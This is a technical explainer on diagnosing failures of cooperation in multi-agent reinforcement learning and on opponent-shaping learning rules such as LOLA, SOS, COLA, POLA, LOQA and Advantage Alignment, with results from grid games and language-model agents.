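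To draw the diagram for a grid game, an experimenter has to produce reliable cooperators and defectors, combine them in every proportion, and average their rewards. Hughes and colleagues restricted what some agents could do, as described earlier. In Cleanup, they produced defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean. This did not make the other agents clean, so the researchers also gave those agents a small share in the group's reward.

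Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) changed the rewards instead in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine fast grid games. They trained cooperators in groups where every agent learned from the group's total reward, and defectors in groups where each agent learned from its own. Results averaged over 30 episodes showed that all nine games were dilemmas. In Clean Up, their version of Cleanup, the motive to defect was greed, because apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, and once enough agents were cleaning, any other agent did better by leaving the work to them. In the open-field version of Harvest, the motive was fear, because a single defector was enough to ruin the other agents' returns by taking the last apple in each patch.

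Language-model agents can be made to cooperate or defect with a line in the prompt instead of training. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of five copies of GPT-6-Luna in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules that the agents had to discover. They told the cooperators that the group's total mattered more than their own score, and told the defectors to care only about their own. In the Harvest version, an agent scored more by defecting, however many others cooperated. In the Cleanup version, agents had a reason to defect when others cooperated (greed) but not when all the others defected (fear), because a lone cleaner at least got some apples to grow.

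In the SocialJax Harvest diagram, an agent surrounded by cooperators did better by cooperating too, whereas in the OpenSocialJax one it did better by defecting. The games and agents differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that the SocialJax defectors had learned to pick apples among other selfish agents, where grabbing everything at once makes sense. A more skilful defector might have taken extra apples from its restrained neighbours without destroying the patches. A Schelling diagram compares only the policies the experimenter chooses, so it can show that a temptation to defect exists more easily than it can rule one out.

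*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) points out that the method also requires sorting policies into cooperating and defecting ones. With human players, the experimenter has to sort them afterwards, based on what each person did. When agents differ in their abilities or rewards, a single pair of curves can hide that only some of them are tempted to defect. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore draws separate curves for each type of agent. It finds, for example, that both high-reward and low-reward agents in an unequal version of Harvest earn more by defecting.

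### Testing whether the harm returns to the agent

Once the dilemma is established, the most informative single test is to replace each agent's own reward with the group's total reward and train again. If the agents now cooperate, they have the necessary skills, and they probably failed before because much of the damage from each agent's actions fell on others. SocialJax includes this comparison and some intermediate cases. In the middle column of the table, each agent values another agent's reward half as much as its own. Returns are comparable only within a row.

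| Game | Own reward | Half weight on others | Group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open field | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |

In Harvest, the same kind of agent earned six times as much when it trained on the group's reward, so restraint was possible with that map and learning algorithm. In Clean Up, it is also worth testing a mix of individual and group reward. Under a purely group reward, an agent gets credit for every apple anyone picks, so it has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and an idle agent earns as much as a busy one. *SocialJax*, by Guo and colleagues, suggests that keeping some individual reward reduces this problem. A group that fails even under a group reward may therefore have a credit assignment problem rather than a lack of skill.

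A related test is to add agents one at a time. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained a single agent to pick apples in a version of Harvest and then added learners until there were seven. The group's total reward was highest with one agent. Groups of two to four kept the field productive in all five runs, but groups of five to seven stripped it of apples. The agents had already learned to pick sustainably and stopped doing so as the group grew. Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to each agent bearing a smaller share of the lost regrowth in a larger group. Their comparison is better controlled than that of Perolat and colleagues, who used different maps for the single agent and the group.

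More agents can also simply pick faster, so adding agents does not isolate the incentive on its own. If the full-sized group keeps the field alive under a group reward, crowding cannot be the whole explanation. (Willis and colleagues go on to measure how much reward the agents have to share before cooperation returns.)

### Raising the discount factor

If the agents do bear the damage themselves, they may still discount it too heavily. Raising γ and leaving everything else unchanged tests this. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, using 2,500 Q-learning agents on a square grid. Each agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and the same choice applied to all its neighbours. The payoffs were R = 1, S = −0.1, T = 1.1 and P = 0, so the temptation to defect was small. Before choosing, an agent saw only how many of its neighbours had cooperated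 in the last round.

A moderate amount of cooperation remained at γ = 0.9, but it fell as γ was lowered. At γ = 0.7 or below, it was negligible for every neighbourhood size from 1 to 12. Ku and colleagues conclude that cooperation among such agents depends on a long-term perspective.

The result also shows that practice can differ greatly from theory. These payoffs form a donation game with c = 0.1 and b = 1.1, for which the grim-trigger threshold is only 0.09. But the agents on the grid could not play grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift, because both depend on the agent's own last action, which they did not observe. They also could not punish one neighbour without punishing the rest. An improvement after raising γ therefore does not prove that impatience was the only problem, because greater patience may be making up for poor information.

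The learning rate, which sets how quickly new experience replaces old, can also change the result. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma at many combinations of γ and learning rate. Cooperation was high when γ was high and the learning rate was low. At a low learning rate, even short-sighted agents cooperated to some extent. At a high learning rate, agents mostly defected. Varying γ at a single, badly chosen learning rate could therefore miss the effect of patience.

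### When patience makes agents more aggressive

Patience had the opposite effect in Gathering and Wolfpack, where Leibo and colleagues found more defection at a higher γ. Their explanation for Gathering is that an agent has to hit its rival twice to remove it and benefits only afterwards, so an agent that values future rewards more has more reason to attack.

An example with invented numbers shows how γ determines whether attacking is worthwhile. Suppose two agents share the apples equally, each picking one every two steps. Attacking takes five steps, during which the attacker picks nothing. The rival is then removed for 25 steps, during which the attacker picks twice as fast. The table gives the discounted value of the apples the attacker gives up and of the extra apples it gains.

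| Discount factor | Apples given up | Extra apples gained | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | keep picking |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | attack |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 10.6 | attack |

If apples are so plentiful that an agent is already picking as fast as it can, attacking gains it nothing at any γ. Leibo and colleagues offer no comparable explanation for Wolfpack.

A general rule follows. Let d₀ be the difference in an agent's reward now if it cooperates rather than defects, d₁ the difference one step later, and so on, including the effects of how others respond. The total advantage of cooperating is

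d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + γ³d₃ + …

Raising γ gives more weight to the later terms, so patience favours cooperation if those terms are mostly positive and defection if they are mostly negative. Against a partner that plays win-stay lose-shift, with b = 3 and c = 1, the advantage of cooperating is −1 + 2γ, which rises with γ. In the Gathering example, the first five terms are +0.5 and the next 25 are −0.5, so the advantage is positive for an impatient agent and negative for a patient one.

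In a simulator, an experimenter can estimate these terms before training any agent at a higher γ. The experimenter saves a state of the game and restarts from it many times, making the agent cooperate briefly in half the runs and defect briefly in the other half, then averages the difference in its reward at each later step. If the later differences favour defection, the remedy is to change the game or the rewards. In Gathering, for instance, agents learned to be less aggressive when removed players returned sooner or apples were supplied faster.

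### Adding memory and sight of others

Reciprocity requires an agent to know what others did. According to Zheng and colleagues, many early studies of cooperation among Q-learners let each agent observe only its own previous action. Such an agent cannot treat a cooperator differently from a defector, so its partners have no reason to build a record of cooperating with it. Researchers can test for this problem by including the other agents' recent actions in each agent's observation, along with its own, and checking whether cooperation rises.

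One round of memory is a reasonable start, since two agents then face only four possible situations and can play win-stay lose-shift. A longer memory can help. Zheng and colleagues report that Su and colleagues used multi-agent learning to discover a strategy that looks back two rounds, beats most known strategies in pairs, and raises cooperation when it spreads through a population. But with two actions per agent, two rounds of memory give 16 situations for two agents and 1,024 for five, and an agent that stores a separate value for each situation needs to experience them all.

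Ku and colleagues observed this problem directly. In their grid, an agent's neighbourhood determined both whom it played and how much it saw. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. With one neighbour, agents almost always defected and cooperated only through random exploration. With twelve, most agents rarely encountered the more cooperative situations and never learned what to do in them. They changed their action in about 14 per cent of rounds and usually cooperated for only one round at a time. Even with three neighbours, the average agent valued defection above cooperation whatever it saw, so better information increased cooperation but did not make it the norm.

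A lack of memory probably doesn't explain why the agents in Guo and colleagues' *OpenSocialJax* failed to cooperate. Each language-model agent received a record of its own recent steps, a summary of what it had seen others do, and its own notes from earlier trials. All eight models still emptied the orchard in every trial. When agents fail despite a good record of the past, the next thing to check is what they infer from it.

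### Shortening the delay

Temporal credit assignment can fail even when an agent has a high γ and a full view of the game. An experimenter can test for this by moving the consequence closer to the action that causes it and seeing whether cooperation improves.

Shortening the delay also reduces discounting, so the test needs to correct for this. At γ = 0.99, a loss 200 steps away counts for 13 per cent of its size, and a loss 20 steps away for 82 per cent. An experimenter who cuts the delay from 200 steps to 20 should therefore also cut the loss to about 16 per cent of its original size, which keeps its discounted value the same. Any remaining improvement then comes from easier learning and not from a stronger incentive. Hughes and colleagues did the opposite and delayed a penalty they had added to the agents' rewards.

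Changing the learner while keeping the game and its payoffs the same can also reveal a learning problem. Leibo and colleagues let their agents train on a store of 1,000,000 past steps instead of 100,000, and found less defection in both games. They suggest that the extra experience helped agents to dodge the beam in Gathering and to coordinate in Wolfpack. Larger neural networks made the harder-to-learn behaviour more common, so agents defected more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. If a larger network changes how often agents cooperate, some of their earlier behaviour, whether defection or cooperation, came from failing to learn the alternative.

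Language models can misattribute rewards too. In the Cleanup version of OpenSocialJax, teams usually did better in the second trial than in the first, but with several models, fewer agents cleaned after that and returns fell. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." *OpenSocialJax* suggests that agents who saw only their own apple scores credited a good trial to their harvesting and overlooked the cleaning that made it possible.

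When fewer agents clean, some may be free-riding, or the team may have divided the work efficiently. The total amount of cleaning distinguishes the two. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B teams kept cleaning nearly as much, and their returns held steady or rose. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash teams cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less.

### Replacing the learning partners

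*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that a naive learner's view of the other agents is correct if their policies are frozen. An experimenter can therefore test whether simultaneous learning is the problem by replacing the agent's learning partners with one that follows a fixed policy for responding to the agent's actions.

Tit-for-tat is a convenient fixed partner for testing a learner. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used by Foerster and colleagues, always cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. A naive learner with γ = 0.96 that can see the previous round should therefore learn to cooperate with it. If it does, its patience, memory and exploration are good enough, and the mutual defection between two such learners comes from their learning at the same time. If it defects against tit-for-tat as well, something other than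 simultaneous learning is the problem, such as its patience, memory or exploration.

A second test with a partner that always cooperates is also useful. A selfish agent should learn to exploit this partner. If the agent cooperates instead, it may not have discovered defection, in which case its success with tit-for-tat proves little. A partner that learns very slowly provides an intermediate test between a frozen partner and one that learns at the normal rate.

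Swapping partners is also informative with language models, although their weights do not change during the game. In the Harvest version of OpenSocialJax, agents in a team of five Claude Opus 5.5 copies earned an average of 13.5 each, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol, the next best model. The Claude team kept its orchard alive longest because its agents waited for apples to regrow. When Guo and colleagues put one Claude agent in a group with four other models, the agent wrote in its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others." Its return fell to their level, and the orchard emptied as quickly as it did for teams of those models.

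The agent in the mixed group thus understood regrowth. It failed to cooperate because it had correctly concluded that restraint would not benefit it among these partners. Even in the all-Claude team, almost every agent reached a similar conclusion from the third trial on, and the orchard's lifetime shortened. In the Cleanup version, however, the lone Claude agent kept cleaning while others benefited, which greatly reduced its own return. Written notes are useful for forming hypotheses about why an agent defects, but a model's stated reason may not be what drives its choice, so it is safer to confirm the reason by changing the partners.

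### Hidden gifts

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) studies a failure that looks like selfishness, although the agents have nothing to gain from it. Two agents move around a small grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent receives a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent receives another 1 when both doors are open, so the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around its position, and an episode lasts at most 150 steps. An agent that finds the key on the floor cannot tell whether its partner left it there, so Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key a hidden gift.

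An agent loses no reward by giving up a used key and may gain 1. The game therefore lacks the temptation that defines a social dilemma. The agents' discount factor was 0.99, so impatience is not a plausible explanation for their failure to cooperate either. Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine algorithms, several of them designed for team problems, in ten runs of 10,000 episodes, each with 32 copies of the game in parallel. With every algorithm, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Under three of the algorithms, they learned to open their own doors but rarely opened both, and under four they stopped dropping the key. A single agent could learn to fetch a key and open a door, so the basic skill was learnable.

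Malenfant and Richards then tried giving the agents more information. Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key did not help. Adding the agent's own last action to its observation did, but only for the simplest algorithm they retested, a plain policy-gradient method with a value estimate. These agents now opened both doors far more often than random agents. Their networks could already remember past observations but had no direct record of past actions. Without that record, an agent could not easily connect dropping the key with the shared reward that came later. The other three algorithms still failed, for reasons that remain unclear.

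Changing the rewards confirmed that credit assignment was a large part of the problem. An immediate reward for dropping the key after use made the successful agents learn faster. Penalizing them for holding on to the key backfired because they began to avoid it. Leaving only the shared reward made cooperation much rarer, because the agents lost the early individual reward that helped them learn what the key was for. A designer who relied on this group-reward test alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

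The policy-gradient agents that did learn were still erratic. Malenfant and Richards trace this to the agents' changing policies by splitting the expected return into an individual part and a collective part. The collective part is the expected value of γᵀ·r_c, where r_c is the shared reward and T is the step at which the second door opens. Whether and when it opens depends on the partner, which is still learning. They therefore corrected the update with an estimate of how the collective part changes with the partner's policy. In a simpler version, which they call self-correction, each agent uses its own policy in place of its partner's, on the grounds that the best policy is the same for both.

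Over 26,000 episodes, the policy-gradient agents reached fairly high success rates with and without self-correction, but self-correction gave the most stable results. Two versions of Foerster and colleagues' method, which uses the partner's actual policy, reached similar median success rates in the same time but varied more. When Malenfant and Richards reversed the sign of the self-correction term, agents competed for the key and joint success fell, which suggests that the term affects cooperation as well as noise. Self-correction requires agents to know which part of their reward is collective. The evidence comes from two agents on a four-by-four grid.

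The case also shows that a factor can contribute to the failure even if fixing it alone has no effect. Better information about the past did not help most of the algorithms, presumably because another obstacle remained. When a change has no effect, it can be worth keeping it while trying the next one.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do badly although no one gains by defecting | Missing skills or poor credit assignment, not a social dilemma | Train the skills alone first; add the agent's own past actions to its observation |
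| Cooperation rises when γ rises | Heavy discounting | Keep the higher γ, or bring the benefits of cooperation forward |
| Aggression rises when γ rises | The delayed payoff favours defection | Reduce what an attack earns later |
| Agents behave the same whatever others did before | No memory, or no sight of others' actions | Add one round of past actions, and more only if it helps |
| Cooperation appears when the delay shrinks but the discounted loss stays the same | Poor temporal credit assignment | Give a reward or penalty close to the action that matters |
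| An agent cooperates with a fixed, responsive partner but not with another learner | Each learner treats the others as fixed | Use learning rules that anticipate the partner's changes, or train with varied partners |
| Agents cooperate on a group reward but not on their own | The harm falls on others | Change the rewards, or introduce payments, contracts or reputations |
| Agents fail on a group reward but succeed on a mixture of group and own reward | The group reward hides each agent's contribution | Keep part of the individual reward |

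## Learning rules that anticipate another agent's next update

A naive learner can defect even with a high discount factor γ, because γ applies only to rewards within a game. The two agents play a batch of games, update their policies, and play again. If agent 1 cooperates whatever its partner does, the partner learns to defect in the next batch. Agent 1 doesn't account for this loss at any value of γ, because its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is calculated using the partner's current policy, θ₂.

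In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its own update partly to influence what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the approach with a rule called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), and most later rules either fix problems in LOLA or simplify it.

### Deriving LOLA

Agent 1 assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which will next take the step

Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

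where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂ and η is the step size that agent 1 assumes. Agent 1 then tries to improve V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the partner's update, instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The added product measures how much the partner's step helps agent 1. Both of its factors depend on θ₁, so differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives three terms:

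∇₁V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁)Δθ₂ + (∇₁Δθ₂)∇₂V₁

The first of the three terms is the naive gradient. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) calls the other two "anticipate" and "shape". Agent 1 uses the anticipate term to adapt to the policy its partner is about to have, and the shape term to change its own policy so that the partner's update goes in a direction more useful to agent 1.

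Foerster and colleagues kept only the naive and shaping terms. Since ∇₁Δθ₂ equals η∇₁∇₂V₂, their update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁]

Agent 1 uses the partner's return V₂ in this formula only to predict what the partner will learn, and does not value V₂ itself.

### Why shaping favours conditional cooperation

Wolfe and Plotkin's reactive agents, which cooperate with probability p after a partner's cooperation and q after its defection, show what the extra term does. Suppose that two such agents play the repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and that both start with p = q = 0.5. Working out the gradients for agent 1, using long-run average payoffs, gives these values:

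| Probability | Naive gradient | Shaping term | Sum if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ (after cooperation) | −0.5 | +2η | +1.5 |
| q₁ (after defection) | −0.5 | −2η | −2.5 |

The naive gradient lowers both probabilities, because cooperating lowers agent 1's payoff and its partner does not yet respond. The shaping term raises p₁ and lowers q₁. Either change makes agent 1 more responsive, which makes cooperating more rewarding for the partner and shifts the partner's next update towards cooperation. If η is above 0.25, agent 1 learns both to reward cooperation and to punish defection, moving towards tit-for-tat. Once p₁ − q₁ exceeds c/b = 0.5, even a naive partner does better by cooperating more.

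Shaping also gives agents a reason to punish, which tit-for-tat lacked in Geng and colleagues' analysis. A LOLA agent takes into account that an unpunished partner will learn to defect. Hutter started pairs of agents close to conditional cooperation to see whether it would last. Naive learners' strategies became less and less conditional, and their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred updates. Pairs of LOLA agents kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates of the experiment.

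### Early results and the Coin Game

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for naive pairs. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while naive pairs averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the figures for LOLA were 66.4 per cent and −1.17.

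Foerster and colleagues also mixed the rules. The table shows what the agent in each row earned per round.

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earned more with LOLA whichever rule its partner used, so in this game a selfish designer has a reason to adopt it. A naive partner benefited too, but less than the LOLA agent did. An agent that correctly assumed its partner was a LOLA learner and tried to outguess it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 it would have earned with ordinary LOLA.

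The Coin Game tests whether the rule works when cooperating takes a series of moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear one at a time. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Each agent averages zero if both take every coin they can reach, and half a point per coin if both take only their own colour.

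Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when the agents could read each other's network weights, and about 60 per cent when they had to infer a model of their partner from its actions. These experiments date from 2017 and used small recurrent networks, but they established the two tests that most later rules had to pass.

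### SOS: when both agents expect the other to yield

LOLA can make both agents worse off in a game that naive learners handle reasonably well. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, demonstrate this with two riders who face opposite directions on a tandem bicycle. They pedal with forces x and y, and their rewards are

V₁ = 2x − (x + y)² and V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

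Each rider likes to pedal forwards, but both lose if their forces, x and y, do not cancel out. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1 and get an average reward of 0. With a step size of 0.1, LOLA agents settle at x + y = 4/3 and average −4/9. Each agent pushes harder because it expects the other to respond by pushing less, but both do this, so neither pushes less. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

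If the agents use the anticipation term but not the shaping term, they return to x + y = 1. This older rule, LookAhead, is stable but mostly leads to defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) keeps the anticipation term and multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every update. If the shaping term points the same way as the LookAhead step, p can be 1. If it points the other way, SOS reduces p until shaping cancels at most a set fraction of that step, such as half. SOS also shrinks p towards zero when the naive gradients become small, so that the agents can converge.

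Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS agents converge to a stable fixed point if they start near it and the step size is small enough. A stable fixed point is roughly the equivalent, for several learners, of a local minimum in ordinary optimisation. In 300 runs, SOS agents averaged 0 in the tandem game and matched LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

SOS leaves the riders at the selfish equilibrium, which is stable but not the best outcome, since they would average 0.25 each at x + y = 1/2. Getting people to use SOS is also a problem. Hutter paired it with LOLA in the tandem game and found that the LOLA agent exploits the SOS agent. Two designers would both do better if both chose SOS, but each gains by choosing LOLA, so the choice of learning rule is a prisoner's dilemma.

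### COLA: when each agent misjudges how the other learns

Two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is naive. If each instead assumes that the other uses LOLA, both are still wrong, because the other has made the same correction. Adding more levels of this reasoning may not help. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the updates grow without limit as the number of levels increases.

Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, avoid the regress by defining what it means for both agents to be right. If f₁ and f₂ are the two agents' updates and α is the step size, the updates are consistent when

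f₁ = α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = α∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

for all policies θ₁ and θ₂. Each agent then responds to the update that the other will actually make. COLA trains two neural networks to produce updates that satisfy these equations as nearly as possible, and then uses the networks to train the agents.

This made learning work over a wider range of step sizes. With a large step in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and earned close to the highest total payoff. In a bargaining game, one player proposes to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and the other can reject an unfair split and leave both with nothing. COLA was the only rule compared that consistently reached the fair split with a large step. With small steps, every rule led to the unfair split and to defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

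However, consistency did not solve the problem in the tandem game. Willi and colleagues proved that even consistent agents can move away from stable fixed points, a behavior earlier researchers had attributed to LOLA's mistaken assumption. The riders' overconfidence seems to come from shaping itself, at least when both agents do it.

### POLA: when the result depends on how a policy is stored

The same policy can be represented in different ways, and the choice changes what a gradient step does. One agent might store its probability of cooperating directly, while another stores the log-odds, as neural networks usually do. Raising the log-odds by 1 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.95 to 0.98. A step of a given size in the probability itself has the same effect at either starting point. LOLA's prediction of the partner's update therefore depends on how the policy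 is represented, which is not part of the game.

Zhao and colleagues proposed POLA (proximal LOLA) in 2022 to remove LOLA's dependence on how a policy is parameterised. According to *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024), a POLA agent looks for a policy with a higher return while keeping its action probabilities close to the old ones. Because POLA measures the distance between policies by their behaviour, two agents that behave alike get the same update even if their policies are parameterised differently. However, each update requires many smaller optimisation steps, including simulated steps for the partner, and the computer has to keep all of them in memory to differentiate through them.

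### LOQA and Advantage Alignment: shaping without simulating an update

LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) models how the partner acts instead of how it learns. It assumes that the partner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q₂), where Q₂ is the return the partner can expect from that action. This return depends on what agent 1 does afterwards. If agent 1 responds to defection by defecting, defection becomes less valuable to the partner, which should then defect less. Agent 1 can estimate this effect from games it has already played, without simulating an update or calculating second derivatives.

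In the Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid, LOQA agents earned an average of 0.3 with each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. They lost only 0.05 against an agent that always defects. Training took 2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 8 hours for POLA. On larger grids, an agent has to travel further to retaliate, so it is less likely to discover retaliation by chance. To pass Aghajohari and colleagues' test, agents had to both cooperate with a copy of themselves and resist a defector. All three LOQA runs passed on every grid up to 6 × 6, and two of three passed on a 7 × 7 grid. No run of POLA or M-FOS, a method that learns how to shape opponents over many updates, passed on any grid larger than 3 × 3.

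Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce the same idea to a change in one quantity. An agent's *advantage* at step t, written A₁,ₜ for agent 1, is how much better its expected return is after the actions at that step than it was before them. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁,ₜ with

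A*ₜ = A₁,ₜ + βγ · (Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁,ₖ) · A₂,ₜ

and the full update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · E[Σₜ γᵗ A*ₜ ∇₁ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ)]

where E is the average over games, π₁(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that agent 1 takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and β sets the weight of shaping.

The added product follows from the assumption about how the partner acts. If the partner's action at an earlier step k turned out well for agent 1, then A₁,ₖ is positive, and agent 1 benefits if the partner takes that action more often. Agent 1 can make that action more rewarding to the partner by later choosing actions that give the partner a positive advantage, A₂,ₜ. Adding up the effects of all earlier steps gives the sum in brackets.

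Suppose the last round left agent 1 better off by 1 than it expected. Cooperating now would leave it worse off by 0.5 and its partner better off by 1. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, A* is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.31, so agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate, whereas a naive learner would become less likely to. If the last round had instead left agent 1 worse off by 1 than it expected, A* would be −1.31, and it would cooperate less. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents did play something close to tit-for-tat.

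Duque and colleagues show that the shaping terms in LOLA and LOQA are also products of the two agents' advantages, although the proof for LOLA needs a strong condition on how the policies are parameterised. They also prove that their own term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The term therefore doesn't push agents away from a cooperative equilibrium, but it doesn't push them out of mutual defection either, so shaping has to take effect before they settle there.

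The rule is simple enough to use with large networks, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models. Duque and colleagues also tested it on a seven-player version of Harvest, in which five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two greedy agents. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a strong selfish learner scores 1, their agents scored 1.63, and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. They picked the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

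The choice of β changed what the agents learned. At β = 0.5, agents in most runs learned to eat apples as fast as possible. At β = 1, each agent guarded a bush, drove others away and picked with moderate restraint. These agents achieved the score of 1.63. At β = 2, the agents rotated among the bushes and left some apples on each. This gave the highest return for the group, but the agents did badly once greedy ones joined. A designer who tuned β only by how well copies of an agent do together would therefore have chosen the version easiest to exploit.

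### How large a step to assume

In LOLA, η is a guess at the partner's step size and may differ from the real value, δ. Hutter varied η in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with transparent players, so each could predict how the other would act towards it. To stop them from predicting each other forever, each had to choose without a prediction at least 0.1 per cent of the time. The agents updated after every game, and Hutter ran each setting 100 times for 1,000 updates.

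When η was much smaller than δ, the agents behaved like naive learners and always defected. Mutual cooperation became almost certain when η was about three times δ. When η was much larger than that, mutual cooperation was less reliable but still the most common outcome. Hutter found a similar pattern in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the average final payoff when both agents used LOLA with the same η and δ was 1. Mutual cooperation pays 30 in both games.

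| Assumed step η | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 29.0 | 19.9 |
| 30 | 23.9 | 19.7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gained little by assuming a larger step than its partner did, so there was no arms race. The result was different in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight gets 40 if the other swerves, but −30 if neither does, so a driver can gain by convincing the other that it will not swerve. An agent with η = 3 averaged 33 against an agent with η = 1, which averaged 9.8. Against an agent with η = 10, the η = 3 agent averaged 39.4 and its opponent averaged 1.

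With large steps and the first-order formula derived above, both drivers could learn to go straight under either LOLA or SOS, because each expected the other to give in. Willi and colleagues also saw both rules end in a crash, but LOLA avoided it when it used the exact value of V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of the approximation. The Taylor expansion is accurate only for small steps, but small steps produce little shaping.

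Anticipation may not help agents coordinate either. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that LOLA and SOS agents tend to settle on the worse equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, where each gets 1 instead of 4. Success in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence about how a rule will do in other dilemmas, and η needs testing in the game where the agents will be used.

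### More than two agents

The formulas extend easily to larger groups. In LOLA, an agent adds one shaping term for each other agent. In Advantage Alignment, it replaces A₂,ₜ with the sum of the other agents' advantages, a form that *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) also uses. But this sum does not distinguish between the other agents, so if one has behaved badly, the rule favours actions that hurt the group as a whole, including the agents that cooperated.

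Influence also weakens as a group grows. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) used a group prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises every other agent's by 2. Suppose one agent matches its level of cooperation to the share of the others that cooperate. With three players, each additional cooperator raises that share by 1/2 and gets back 2 × 1/2 = 1, which exactly offsets its loss. With five players, it gets back only 0.5, so a single reciprocating agent is no longer enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the others.

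Souly and colleagues placed one shaping agent, using either LOLA or SHAPER (a relative of M-FOS), among naive learners in four games with three to five players. These groups often earned more total reward than groups of only naive learners, but the advantage shrank as the number of players grew. SHAPER usually did better than LOLA.

Adding more shaping agents did not always help. In the group prisoner's dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the players used SHAPER. When SHAPER agents were in the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell. In games where most players had to cooperate for anyone to benefit, several shaping agents generally failed to coordinate.

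The seven-player Harvest result looks better, but five of the seven agents followed the same trained policy, whereas in the study by Souly and colleagues a single agent had to shape several naive ones. Shaping may scale well when one designer controls most of the group, but there is much less evidence that it does when most of the agents belong to other people.

### Choosing a rule

The rules differ most in what they need to know about the other agent.

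| Rule | Must know about the other agent | Computing cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Policy parameters and rewards | Second derivatives | Both agents may push too hard |
| SOS | Same as LOLA | Slightly more than LOLA | The stable outcome may be a poor one |
| COLA | Same as LOLA, over a wide range of policies | Two extra networks to train first | Tested only on small two-player games |
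| POLA | Same as LOLA | Many inner steps per update | Slow, and weak on larger grids |
| LOQA | Rewards, to estimate the value of its actions | Close to ordinary policy-gradient learning | Requires discrete actions and a partner that follows its values |
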